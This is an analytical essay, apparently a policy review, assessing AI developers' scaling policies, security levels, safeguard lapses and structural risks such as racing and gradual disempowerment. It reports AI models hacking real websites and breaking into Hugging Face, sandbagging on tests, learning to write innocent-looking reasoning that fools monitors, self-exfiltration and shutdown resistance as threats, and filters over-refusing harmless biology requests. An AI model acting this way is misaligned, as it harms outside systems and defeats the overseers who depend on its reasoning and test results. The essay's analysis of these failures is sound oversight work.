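AI developers have already had to revise their assumptions about how a model could be dangerous. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long texts. Even if such a model learned no dangerous biology in training, a user could give it research papers on the subject and ask for help applying them. An assessor who tested only what the model learned in training might therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

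The paper recommends looking for problems like this through "open-ended" red-teaming, in which people with relevant expertise, enough time and good access to the model look for dangers of any kind. If they find a serious one, the developer works out how it could cause harm and updates its tests and safeguards. Some of the red-teamers should come from outside the company, which should promise not to suppress their findings.

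In June 2026, no leading policy had a thorough process for finding new kinds of danger, judging by the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected. Anthropic's policy specified no measures for finding them before release. The company relied on published research, expert advice, its own safety work and lessons from models already in use. Google DeepMind promised to keep considering other possible areas of risk, but didn't explain how. Meta probably came closest, with workshops where experts looked for new catastrophic outcomes and the company designed tests for any they found.

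OpenAI's framework has become weaker on identifying new risks. The first version, released in December 2023, two months after Campos's criticism, described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated effort to find new ones. SaferAI's graders found no equivalent in the current version.

SaferAI says that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The aviation industry often learned from accidents what it had missed, but after a global or irreversible harm, it might be too late for AI developers to do the same.

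A company can also divide its account of known dangers among several documents. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework has two and also covers harmful manipulation. Someone who read only the scaling policy would underestimate how many dangers Anthropic considers.

### Abilities that are dangerous together

ISO 31000 tells organisations to consider combinations and sequences of risks, and Campos thought scaling policies neglected this. Suppose one model is good at hacking but can't work alone for more than an hour, while another can work alone for a week but can't hack. Neither could run a long cyberattack, but a model with both abilities might. If a developer sets a separate threshold for each ability, a model could fall just below both and still be more dangerous than a model that crosses only one.

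OpenAI's disputed rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was at least an attempt to deal with this, since the company read it as covering models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. Concern about this combination proved sensible in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

An overall assessment like Anthropic's Risk Report is better suited to evaluating combinations of abilities than separate thresholds are, because the company can discuss any pair that worries it. It still has to think of the pair, so it would benefit from having outsiders look for combinations too.

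### Who decides and who checks

Campos and colleagues want developers to put a named senior manager in charge of each major risk. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, should advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Someone responsible for launching a model on time has a reason to play down its dangers, so the objections need to come from someone without that responsibility.

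Of the twelve companies SaferAI graded, only Anthropic had an executive dedicated to risk management, its Responsible Scaling Officer. But the graders couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Under the current policy, the officer and the chief executive normally approve the Risk Reports together. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it means the officer can't independently check those approvals.

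OpenAI separates the two roles more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group only advises the leadership, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, the leadership can make decisions without the group. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing the leadership's power to override the group. This would make the group more independent, but it would also give the group the final decision, and OpenAI would then need someone else to challenge that decision.

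Meta's policy says that either its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous model, but version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still review these responses, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy.

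Independent audits are rare too. Seven of the twelve policies that SaferAI graded didn't mention internal audits of AI risk. Anthropic did better on outside audits by committing to roughly annual reviews, but these cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Similarly, a bank's auditor could confirm that staff had filled in every loan form without checking whether the borrowers could repay.

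The full outside reviews in Anthropic's newer policy are an improvement because they address the substance of its safety arguments, but the policy requires them only in limited circumstances. xAI, by contrast, weakened its commitment to outside scrutiny. In its February 2025 draft policy, it promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of what it publishes.

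Anthropic's decision to go public could help a little, because many stock exchanges require listed companies to have internal auditors. These auditors know how to check whether a company follows its own rules, but they may know little about AI. Anthropic would have to give them technical help and ask them to examine catastrophic risk as well as its accounts.

### Reporting to the people at risk

Campos also considered it a "bare minimum" for companies to tell people about catastrophic dangers they never agreed to accept. He welcomed Anthropic's original plan to publish information after releasing a model, but noted that by then the public would already have faced much of the risk.

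Anthropic said it wanted version 3.0 of its policy to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule, whether or not it is releasing a model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain in the system card how the model affects its assessment. The public therefore gets more information, and sooner, than in 2023.

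An AI model can put the public at risk before its release. A company's staff may use a new model for weeks or months, during which someone could steal it or it could attack other people's systems. An unreleased OpenAI model harmed people at Hugging Face. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, and it said the tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

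Outside testers also need freedom to publish what they find. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let them write their reports without interference. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by allowing reviewers of a full Risk Report to publish their disagreements with its main claims. No company in the study described a process for consulting the public about how much risk to accept. Members of the public who read a Risk Report and think the danger is too high have no formal way to object.

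## Whether the safeguards are cautious enough

A developer could follow every step of standard risk management and still choose safeguards that are too weak. The Federation of American Scientists thought Anthropic and OpenAI did too little in their first policies. It pointed out that nobody had studied whether such measures prevent catastrophes, and argued that developers should therefore err on the side of caution.

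Critics who call for caution may want any of three things. They may want developers to put safeguards in place well before a model becomes dangerous. They may want protection against the strongest attacker who might plausibly target the model, such as a foreign intelligence agency. Or they may want a model to stay under restrictions until the developer has shown it to be safe, even if no test has shown it to be dangerous. A company can meet one of these demands and fail another. Anthropic, for example, tightened its protections before it was sure it had to, but it didn't design them to stop attacks by states.

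### Acting before the danger point

Engineers who don't fully understand a structure usually build in a larger safety margin. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer note that old pressure vessels often have thicker walls than new ones because their designers could not calculate loads precisely. AI developers understand their products far less well than those designers understood theirs, so by the same reasoning developers should stay well short of the danger point.

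The federation found no such distance in OpenAI's 2023 framework. One sign of a Critical level of autonomy was that a model could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning copy its own weights out of the company's computers. OpenAI promised to add enough safeguards to bring the risk down to High if a model reached this level or seemed likely to, and the framework allowed it to keep developing models rated High. The federation objected that a model able to copy itself out could escape every other safeguard too. It wanted a rule against training or even possessing a model that came close to having this ability.

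This objection is slightly overstated, because the definition referred to current security, and OpenAI could have improved its security until the model could no longer escape. But that works only if the company learns in time that the model can escape. Developers learn most of what a model can do by testing it, when it is already running on machines it may be able to leave. The federation's rule would at least have required OpenAI to stop at some weaker model and consider what the next one might do.

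OpenAI has since dropped the threshold. Its 2025 framework lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown as a "research category", a label for dangers that the company doesn't yet think it can track rigorously. The framework's planned response is to convert this ability into a tracked category. If a model turned out to be able to copy itself and evade shutdown, OpenAI would therefore still have to write the rule for handling it. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that some safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened, which is a good reason to write the rule in advance.

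Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer as its safety margin. A fixed buffer lasts for less time when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, as Anthropic now says it has or soon will, the same buffer would last about five months. Anthropic has since replaced the number with a written argument, but it still needs to consider how many months its margin leaves.

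A developer can also lose its safety margin by rewriting a threshold. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons made the wording clearer but moved the threshold closer to the danger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models did not meet the new threshold. It also wrote that they might give such attackers significant help, which means they might have met the old one.

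In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), has come to expect that the company will move a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed the threshold even if it hasn't. He thinks most of the decisions so far have been good. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem silly in a particular case, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily persuade itself that a threshold is silly.

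### Security against states

Filters on a model's answers don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. The usual scale for judging protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
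| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Level 4 matters because it is the lowest level meant to keep out a leading state. A company at Level 3 can hope to stop a ransomware gang, but it should assume that a major intelligence agency could steal its model weights without special effort.

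Anthropic's original ASL-3 standard was close to Level 3. It required that non-state attackers be unlikely to succeed and that states be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". The federation wanted security that would probably stop any attacker, including states. It reasoned that ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that states might well want such a model. The expense is a weak deterrent, since a government that wants a weapon of mass destruction already expects to pay for it. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the standard slightly by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covered.

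ASL-3 is defensible for the main danger it was used to address. Anthropic activated it because its models might help people with basic training make known biological weapons. Leading states can already make those, so they would gain little from stealing such a model. Anthropic reasons similarly in its August 2026 Risk Report, assuming that AI won't much help well-resourced groups with known weapons. Mowshowitz replied that making a weapon much easier to build matters even for a group that could have built it without help. A thief might also lose control of the model or pass it to someone less capable.

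The defence is much weaker for models that might help to design novel weapons or automate AI research, because those abilities are scarce even among states. Yet in August, as Mowshowitz complained, Anthropic still protected its models' weights to the ASL-3 standard and treated nation-states as out of scope. Those models included the unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

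Developers reply that nobody can yet meet the highest standard, Level 5. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic has cited RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but it doesn't explain why a company should stop at Level 3. A company that can't protect a model from states could decide not to train it, though developers answer that a less careful rival might train it instead.

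OpenAI tightened its security as it prepared to release Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Encryption would make a stolen checkpoint much less useful. But the public can't tell from a list of measures which attackers the company expects to stop. RAND designed its scale to answer that question.

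### The charge of unjustified confidence

The essay by Collman and colleagues makes the broadest case that developers are overconfident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence, published it, though the three authors speak only for themselves. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. They examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025, including the OpenAI framework that the company replaced that April. Their argument can be set out like this:

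1. The worst possible outcome of frontier AI is human extinction, so society can't learn from its mistakes as it did with cars.
2. Developers guard against the dangers they can describe, and their lists are probably incomplete.
3. A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't show that the model lacks one.
4. Safeguards can fail, sometimes without anyone noticing.
5. A developer that keeps scaling without estimating what it may have missed is assuming that the leftover risk is small enough to accept.
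6. No developer has given good grounds for that assumption.
7. So the policies imply more confidence than the developers are entitled to.

There is strong evidence that the policies' lists of dangers are incomplete. Meta counted a danger only if it could identify a causal pathway to catastrophe and simulate part of that pathway. Critics objected that failing to find a pathway doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI nevertheless adopted a similar requirement in 2025 and credited Meta's policy as an influence. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough, although a poorly understood danger seems to call for a larger safety margin.

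Critics argue that tests can underestimate what a model can do. They illustrate this by adding words to the companies' sentences, such as inserting "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. A model may fail a test today and pass it next year, once somebody has built better tools around it. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The criticism of OpenAI on sandbagging is partly out of date, because under its 2025 framework the company should either find a way around the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

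The weakest step is the claim that a developer that carries on must believe the risk is small. A developer might think the risk is large but would be larger still if it dropped out. The authors allow for this in a footnote, and complain that Anthropic had never published an analysis showing that its work reduced overall risk. Anthropic did include a section on the benefits of its work in its August 2026 report, and concluded that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz saw some merit in several of the claims but remarked that Anthropic "would think that". Anthropic's favourable assessment of its own work is weak evidence until someone else has checked it.

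The argument requires only that superintelligence could cause extinction, and none of its premises assumes that disaster is likely. Some leading developers have said that extinction is possible. A reader who worries only about an engineered pandemic could accept the premise about incomplete lists and every premise after it, and the authors say that people needn't share their pessimism to see the weaknesses.

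Their recommendations depend partly on their pessimism. They expect an honest estimate would show continued scaling to be reckless, and they expect engineers at AI companies won't find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence. They also say that addressing "almost all catastrophic threats" would count as losing, because the world would have to prevent every catastrophic error indefinitely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or fairly easy to control, could accept their criticism of the policies and conclude only that developers should leave wider safety margins and explain themselves better.

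Anthropic has partly accepted the burden of proof, since its Risk Reports argue for safety instead of just listing test results. Mowshowitz found some of the arguments in August's report less reassuring than he had expected, because Anthropic often identified the clearest form of a danger, explained why that form was unlikely, and inferred that the danger as a whole was unlikely. The MIRI essay describes this same error, which leaves unforeseen forms of the danger out of the estimate.

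Outside review has been limited so far. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment argument, but they called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's later review covered automated research, so neither review examined the section on biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed its most serious lapse.

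### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's best evidence of caution is that it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for proof that its new model needed them. It later judged that the ASL-3 standard was feasible overall.

But the filters that block help with biological weapons missed a large amount of traffic from the start. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, reported that the filters did not run on any of these conversations until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

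Anthropic later had one of its models search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

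This is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about a determined attacker. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person would have been hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only a small sample of those. If three of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. Short conversations are also only partly reassuring. Mowshowitz argued that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

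More importantly, Anthropic itself concluded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Its February report had rated the risk as very low while the gap was still open, because nobody had thought of the vendors' platforms as a source of danger. Anthropic has now corrected that rating to low. The episode is a strong example of the MIRI essay's concern that a company may assume the dangers it has looked for are the only ones that exist.

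In Anthropic's tests, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. In a follow-up letter from Congress to the company, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office found no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incident.

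Anthropic also relies on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to this pressure in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had previously believed it had fixed almost all the causes.

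Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing all this, and it has taken two steps that a company trying to look as safe as possible would not have taken. First, it now measures some of its blind spots. One monitoring system uses a second stage to remove false alarms, which Mowshowitz reports cuts them by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. MIRI researchers had asked companies to publish this kind of trade-off. Second, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low in August, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

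### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's scaling policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company was more careful than its policy required.

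However, that same month an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and according to The Next Web, nobody took the weights or any customer data. But a company that decides to withhold a dangerous model from the public has to make sure its restrictions work, and Anthropic relied on a tip to learn that these had failed.

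### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

OpenAI's promised halt at the Critical level lasts only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model. The 2023 version allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower. The current version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and lets OpenAI decide how much is sufficient.

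OpenAI did slow down, pausing some training for two weeks and holding back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August, with new security requirements in place, it restarted a large run. It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

The sequence seems to comply with the framework, since OpenAI had set its new requirements before it confirmed the rating. But it also shows that if a company suspects a model is nearly Critical, it may be able to avoid the halt by writing the new standard before it declares the rating. The protection then comes almost entirely from the quality of the standard.

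OpenAI published some encouraging results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

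Neither result proves that Astra is safe. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers and restrictions on suspicious accounts. One of these layers, monitoring Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, may be getting weaker. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety report described a substantial decline in how well that reasoning could be monitored.

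OpenAI's next decision was more plainly cautious. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problem was how the model behaved, which most capability thresholds don't cover.

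About seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), after both models broke into its hardest simulated company network. The institute had switched the safeguards off, so its tests confirm that the models are dangerous without them but don't measure how well they work. Anyone who wants the developer to prove safety before release would need strong evidence that the safeguards work, while those who accept OpenAI's framework need only trust the company's judgement that they suffice.

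OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it wasn't running its monitoring on the unreleased model that took part. Anthropic had working filters in May 2025, but a setting turned them off for 50,000 people. Critics have mostly argued about how strong safeguards should be, but stronger ones would also have failed in both cases because they wouldn't have been switched on.

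### What caution costs

Developers can fairly reply that safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, so barring everyone from using a model for security would leave many flaws for attackers to find.

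Biologists have had the same problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its biology filters blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic consulted experts, described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the filter. It reported that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research but would block far fewer harmless requests. Better filters can therefore interfere less with legitimate work without reducing caution by as much. A company also has a commercial reason to loosen its filters, so outsiders should want to see how many dangerous requests the new version misses.

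These burdens are a stronger argument against broad filters than against the other measures critics want. A vaccine researcher loses nothing when Anthropic guards its weights more closely or checks that its filters are running. Those measures cost Anthropic money and slow its research. If it declines to take them, the extra risk falls mostly on people who don't share in the savings.

Selective access can partly satisfy both sides. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced security features to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders later. This is slower than a general release but gives defenders a head start. It depends on the company knowing who has access, which Anthropic's vendors often did not know.

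### Why a quiet record proves little

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the policies describe. Because such events are rare, their absence so far is very weak evidence that developers' safeguards are strong enough.

Suppose one person thinks the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and another thinks it is one in 10,000. For the eighteen months since Anthropic activated ASL-3, the first would have put the chance of no catastrophe at about 98.5%, and the second at about 99.99%. No catastrophe occurred, so an observer who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give the first person a 49.6% chance of being right, barely down from 50%.

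Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk of a catastrophe is below 1% would take about 300 years without one, assuming the risk stays the same each year. But models improve every few months, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2025 is mostly evidence about that year's models.

Mowshowitz expects that nobody will attempt a biological attack until well after AI has made one feasible, because very few people want to build a biological weapon and most people who want to do something difficult never get round to it. During that delay, a company with inadequate safeguards would have the same safety record as a company with excellent ones.

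A record without incidents is much better evidence about common events than about rare ones. If one in every million of the unfiltered exchanges at Anthropic's vendors had been a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 133 attempts, and the review would probably have found some of them. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that such attempts were rare. But the review could not rule out a single successful attempt, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

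## Risks that no single developer's policy covers

The risks that the Federation of American Scientists called structural don't come from any one developer's systems, so they would remain even if every developer kept its filters on and its model weights secure.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most people sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses one to do wrong. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a criminal's act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look further back, at how a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions.

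Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the three perspectives by asking what would have happened if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, it makes sense to treat it as an accident risk. If the risk would have stayed about the same no matter who had behaved better, its causes are structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

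Many risks do not fit a single category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, because bad incentives can also contribute to accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed. In a later comment, one of the writers called the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because things go wrong through a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

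A scaling policy changes the behaviour of one organisation. If a risk would stay about the same after one organisation improved its behaviour, no scaling policy can reduce that risk much, however strict the policy.

### Some hard cases

Suppose several companies cut their safety tests from six weeks to two because each expects the others to do so, and one of their models then causes a disaster that looks like an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

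That crash would probably not have happened if those engineers had left the brake on, so the crash itself does not meet the test for a structural risk. But the pressure would have remained, and another team might have taken a different shortcut. Whether the risk was structural therefore depends on whether one means this crash or the chance of some such crash. Policymakers are usually interested in that overall chance, as is anyone worried about a race between AI developers.

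The concentration of power can also be structural. If AI gives large companies a growing advantage over small ones, a few may dominate the economy without any of them planning it, and if one declined to grow, a rival would take its place. By contrast, a chief executive who secretly used a company's models to seize power would be misusing them, and stopping that person would remove most of the danger. AI might also help governments find each other's hidden nuclear missiles and submarines. Each government would then have more reason to strike early in a crisis, which could lead to nuclear war without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

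A company can prevent the theft of a model by guarding the weights well enough, so theft is not a structural risk. Scaling policies can therefore deal with it fairly well, at least on paper.

### Where the climate analogy fails

The federation compared structural risks to climate change because no single company can stop the sea from rising by cutting its own emissions. It said "unilateral commitments are poor tools" for such risks.

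This comparison is good for harms that build up from many small contributions, but a single AI developer might cause a catastrophe by itself, and a single emitter can't. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights to thieves. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one company improves its security until its own chance of a theft is 1%, the total falls to about 35%. That company has removed about a seventh of the risk without anyone's cooperation, which is more than almost any single emitter could do about climate change. On this point, the climate analogy understates the usefulness of unilateral commitments. But the other four companies still account for most of the danger, and the total would fall to about 5% only if all five made the same improvement. The calculation also assumes that a thief who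 fails at the well-guarded company gives up. If the thief tries another company instead, the first company's improvement reduces the total risk by less.

The analogy also leaves out competition. An AI developer that releases a much better model gives its rivals a strong reason to hurry, whereas a power station that burns more coal puts only limited pressure on others to burn more.

### Why careful companies might still race

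A simple model shows how two developers could both end up racing when both would prefer not to. Suppose that being first to build a very advanced system is worth 100 units to a company. If both companies move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a company that rushes while the other is careful has an 80% chance. There is a 1% chance of catastrophe if both are careful, and each company that rushes adds two percentage points. A catastrophe would cost each company 1,000 units. A company's expected payoff is then:

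chance of being first × 100 − chance of catastrophe × 1,000

| | The other company is careful | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 40 | −10 |
| This company rushes | 50 | 0 |

Each of the two companies gets 10 more units by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 0, although each would have gotten 40 if neither had rushed. This can happen even if neither company is malicious or incompetent.

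The result depends on the invented numbers, especially the size of a company's loss in a catastrophe. Rushing raises a company's expected prize by 30 units but adds an expected loss equal to 2% of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If each company would lose more than 1,500 units in a catastrophe, both would be careful without any agreement. So a developer that fears catastrophe enough has no dilemma, and critics who treat a race as inevitable are assuming that developers don't fear it that much.

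AI companies probably fear a catastrophe such as a pandemic less than society should. A company that weighs only its own losses leaves out almost everyone who would be harmed. Courts can make it pay for damage, but only up to what it owns, which would be trivial next to the cost of such an event.

Some evidence suggests that developers feel this pressure. Senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

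### Why testing one model misses these risks

A bank could replace its loan officers with an AI model that passes every test because it is accurate and honest and refuses to help anyone make a weapon. If every bank did the same, after ten years there might be hardly anyone who understood how lending decisions were made or could take them over.

No test of the model could have revealed this, because the model gives the same answers whether one bank uses it or all of them do. Filtering its conversations wouldn't help, since none of them is harmful, and better protection for its weights wouldn't help either, because nobody stole them. The developer could follow its scaling policy perfectly without changing the outcome.

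A scaling policy might make a race faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and gives rivals reasons to copy them. For instance, he asks new recruits who joined because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this a few times. But he admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

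Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is inducing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad deal for anyone who, like him, considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

A scaling policy could contribute to either race. It gives safety-minded researchers a reason to join a company, and they make its models better as well as safer. It also places no limit on the company's speed as long as its safeguards keep up. But OpenAI delayed training runs in August 2026 because of its policy, which must have slowed the company a little. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, so the claim that scaling policies speed up the race is plausible but unproven.

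### Slow loss of human influence

The bank example is a small version of a much larger worry. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers.
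2. AI will increasingly be able to do this work better or more cheaply.
3. Anyone who refuses to hand the work over will fall behind those who do.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area will make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.
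6. So human influence could shrink until people are unable to get it back.

An earlier paper, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, mentions stories in which people keep handing control to more advanced systems because that is the only way to stay competitive economically and militarily. It singles these out as risks that can arise even when everyone involved is competent and has good intentions.

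The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Pensioners in rich democracies do very little of the work their governments depend on, yet those governments look after them fairly well. People would also still own the AI systems and be able to vote. Kulveit and co-authors can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that laws protecting owners and voters are only as reliable as the institutions that enforce them. This answer makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how likely it is, and there has never been an economy that didn't need people.

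A slow process also gives people time to notice it, which is a reason for optimism, but a scaling policy wouldn't help them notice. Developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, whereas the important change in this scenario is what people have stopped doing. To detect this, a developer would have to look at how its customers use its models, and it would still see only its own share of a change that involves every developer.

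### What the current policies cover

Anthropic comes closest to naming a structural harm in its policy. In version 3.0, its threshold for automated research covers AI systems that could dramatically accelerate work in areas where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its examples were energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now Anthropic tests only for the acceleration of AI research.

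The security, logging and model testing that Anthropic plans at this threshold mostly address other dangers, such as a foreign government stealing a model or the model sabotaging its developers. They would not prevent Anthropic itself, or a government that bought its products, from lawfully gaining an enormous advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's recommendation about malicious chief executives is more relevant to this problem, but the company doesn't promise to follow it unilaterally.

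To manage a structural harm, a company would need a way to tell whether the harm was getting worse, a level at which it would act, and an action that would make a difference. Anthropic has a threshold for one possible cause of harm to the balance of power, but no measure of the harm itself. This isn't risk management, though it is better than not mentioning the harm, because it gives the company's staff and critics something to ask about.

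Anthropic's policy does more to address the race between developers. Version 3.0 requires the company to discuss its competitors in its Risk Reports if it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends its decision to continue partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic need not do any of this if it judges that the industry-wide risk is low.

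An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

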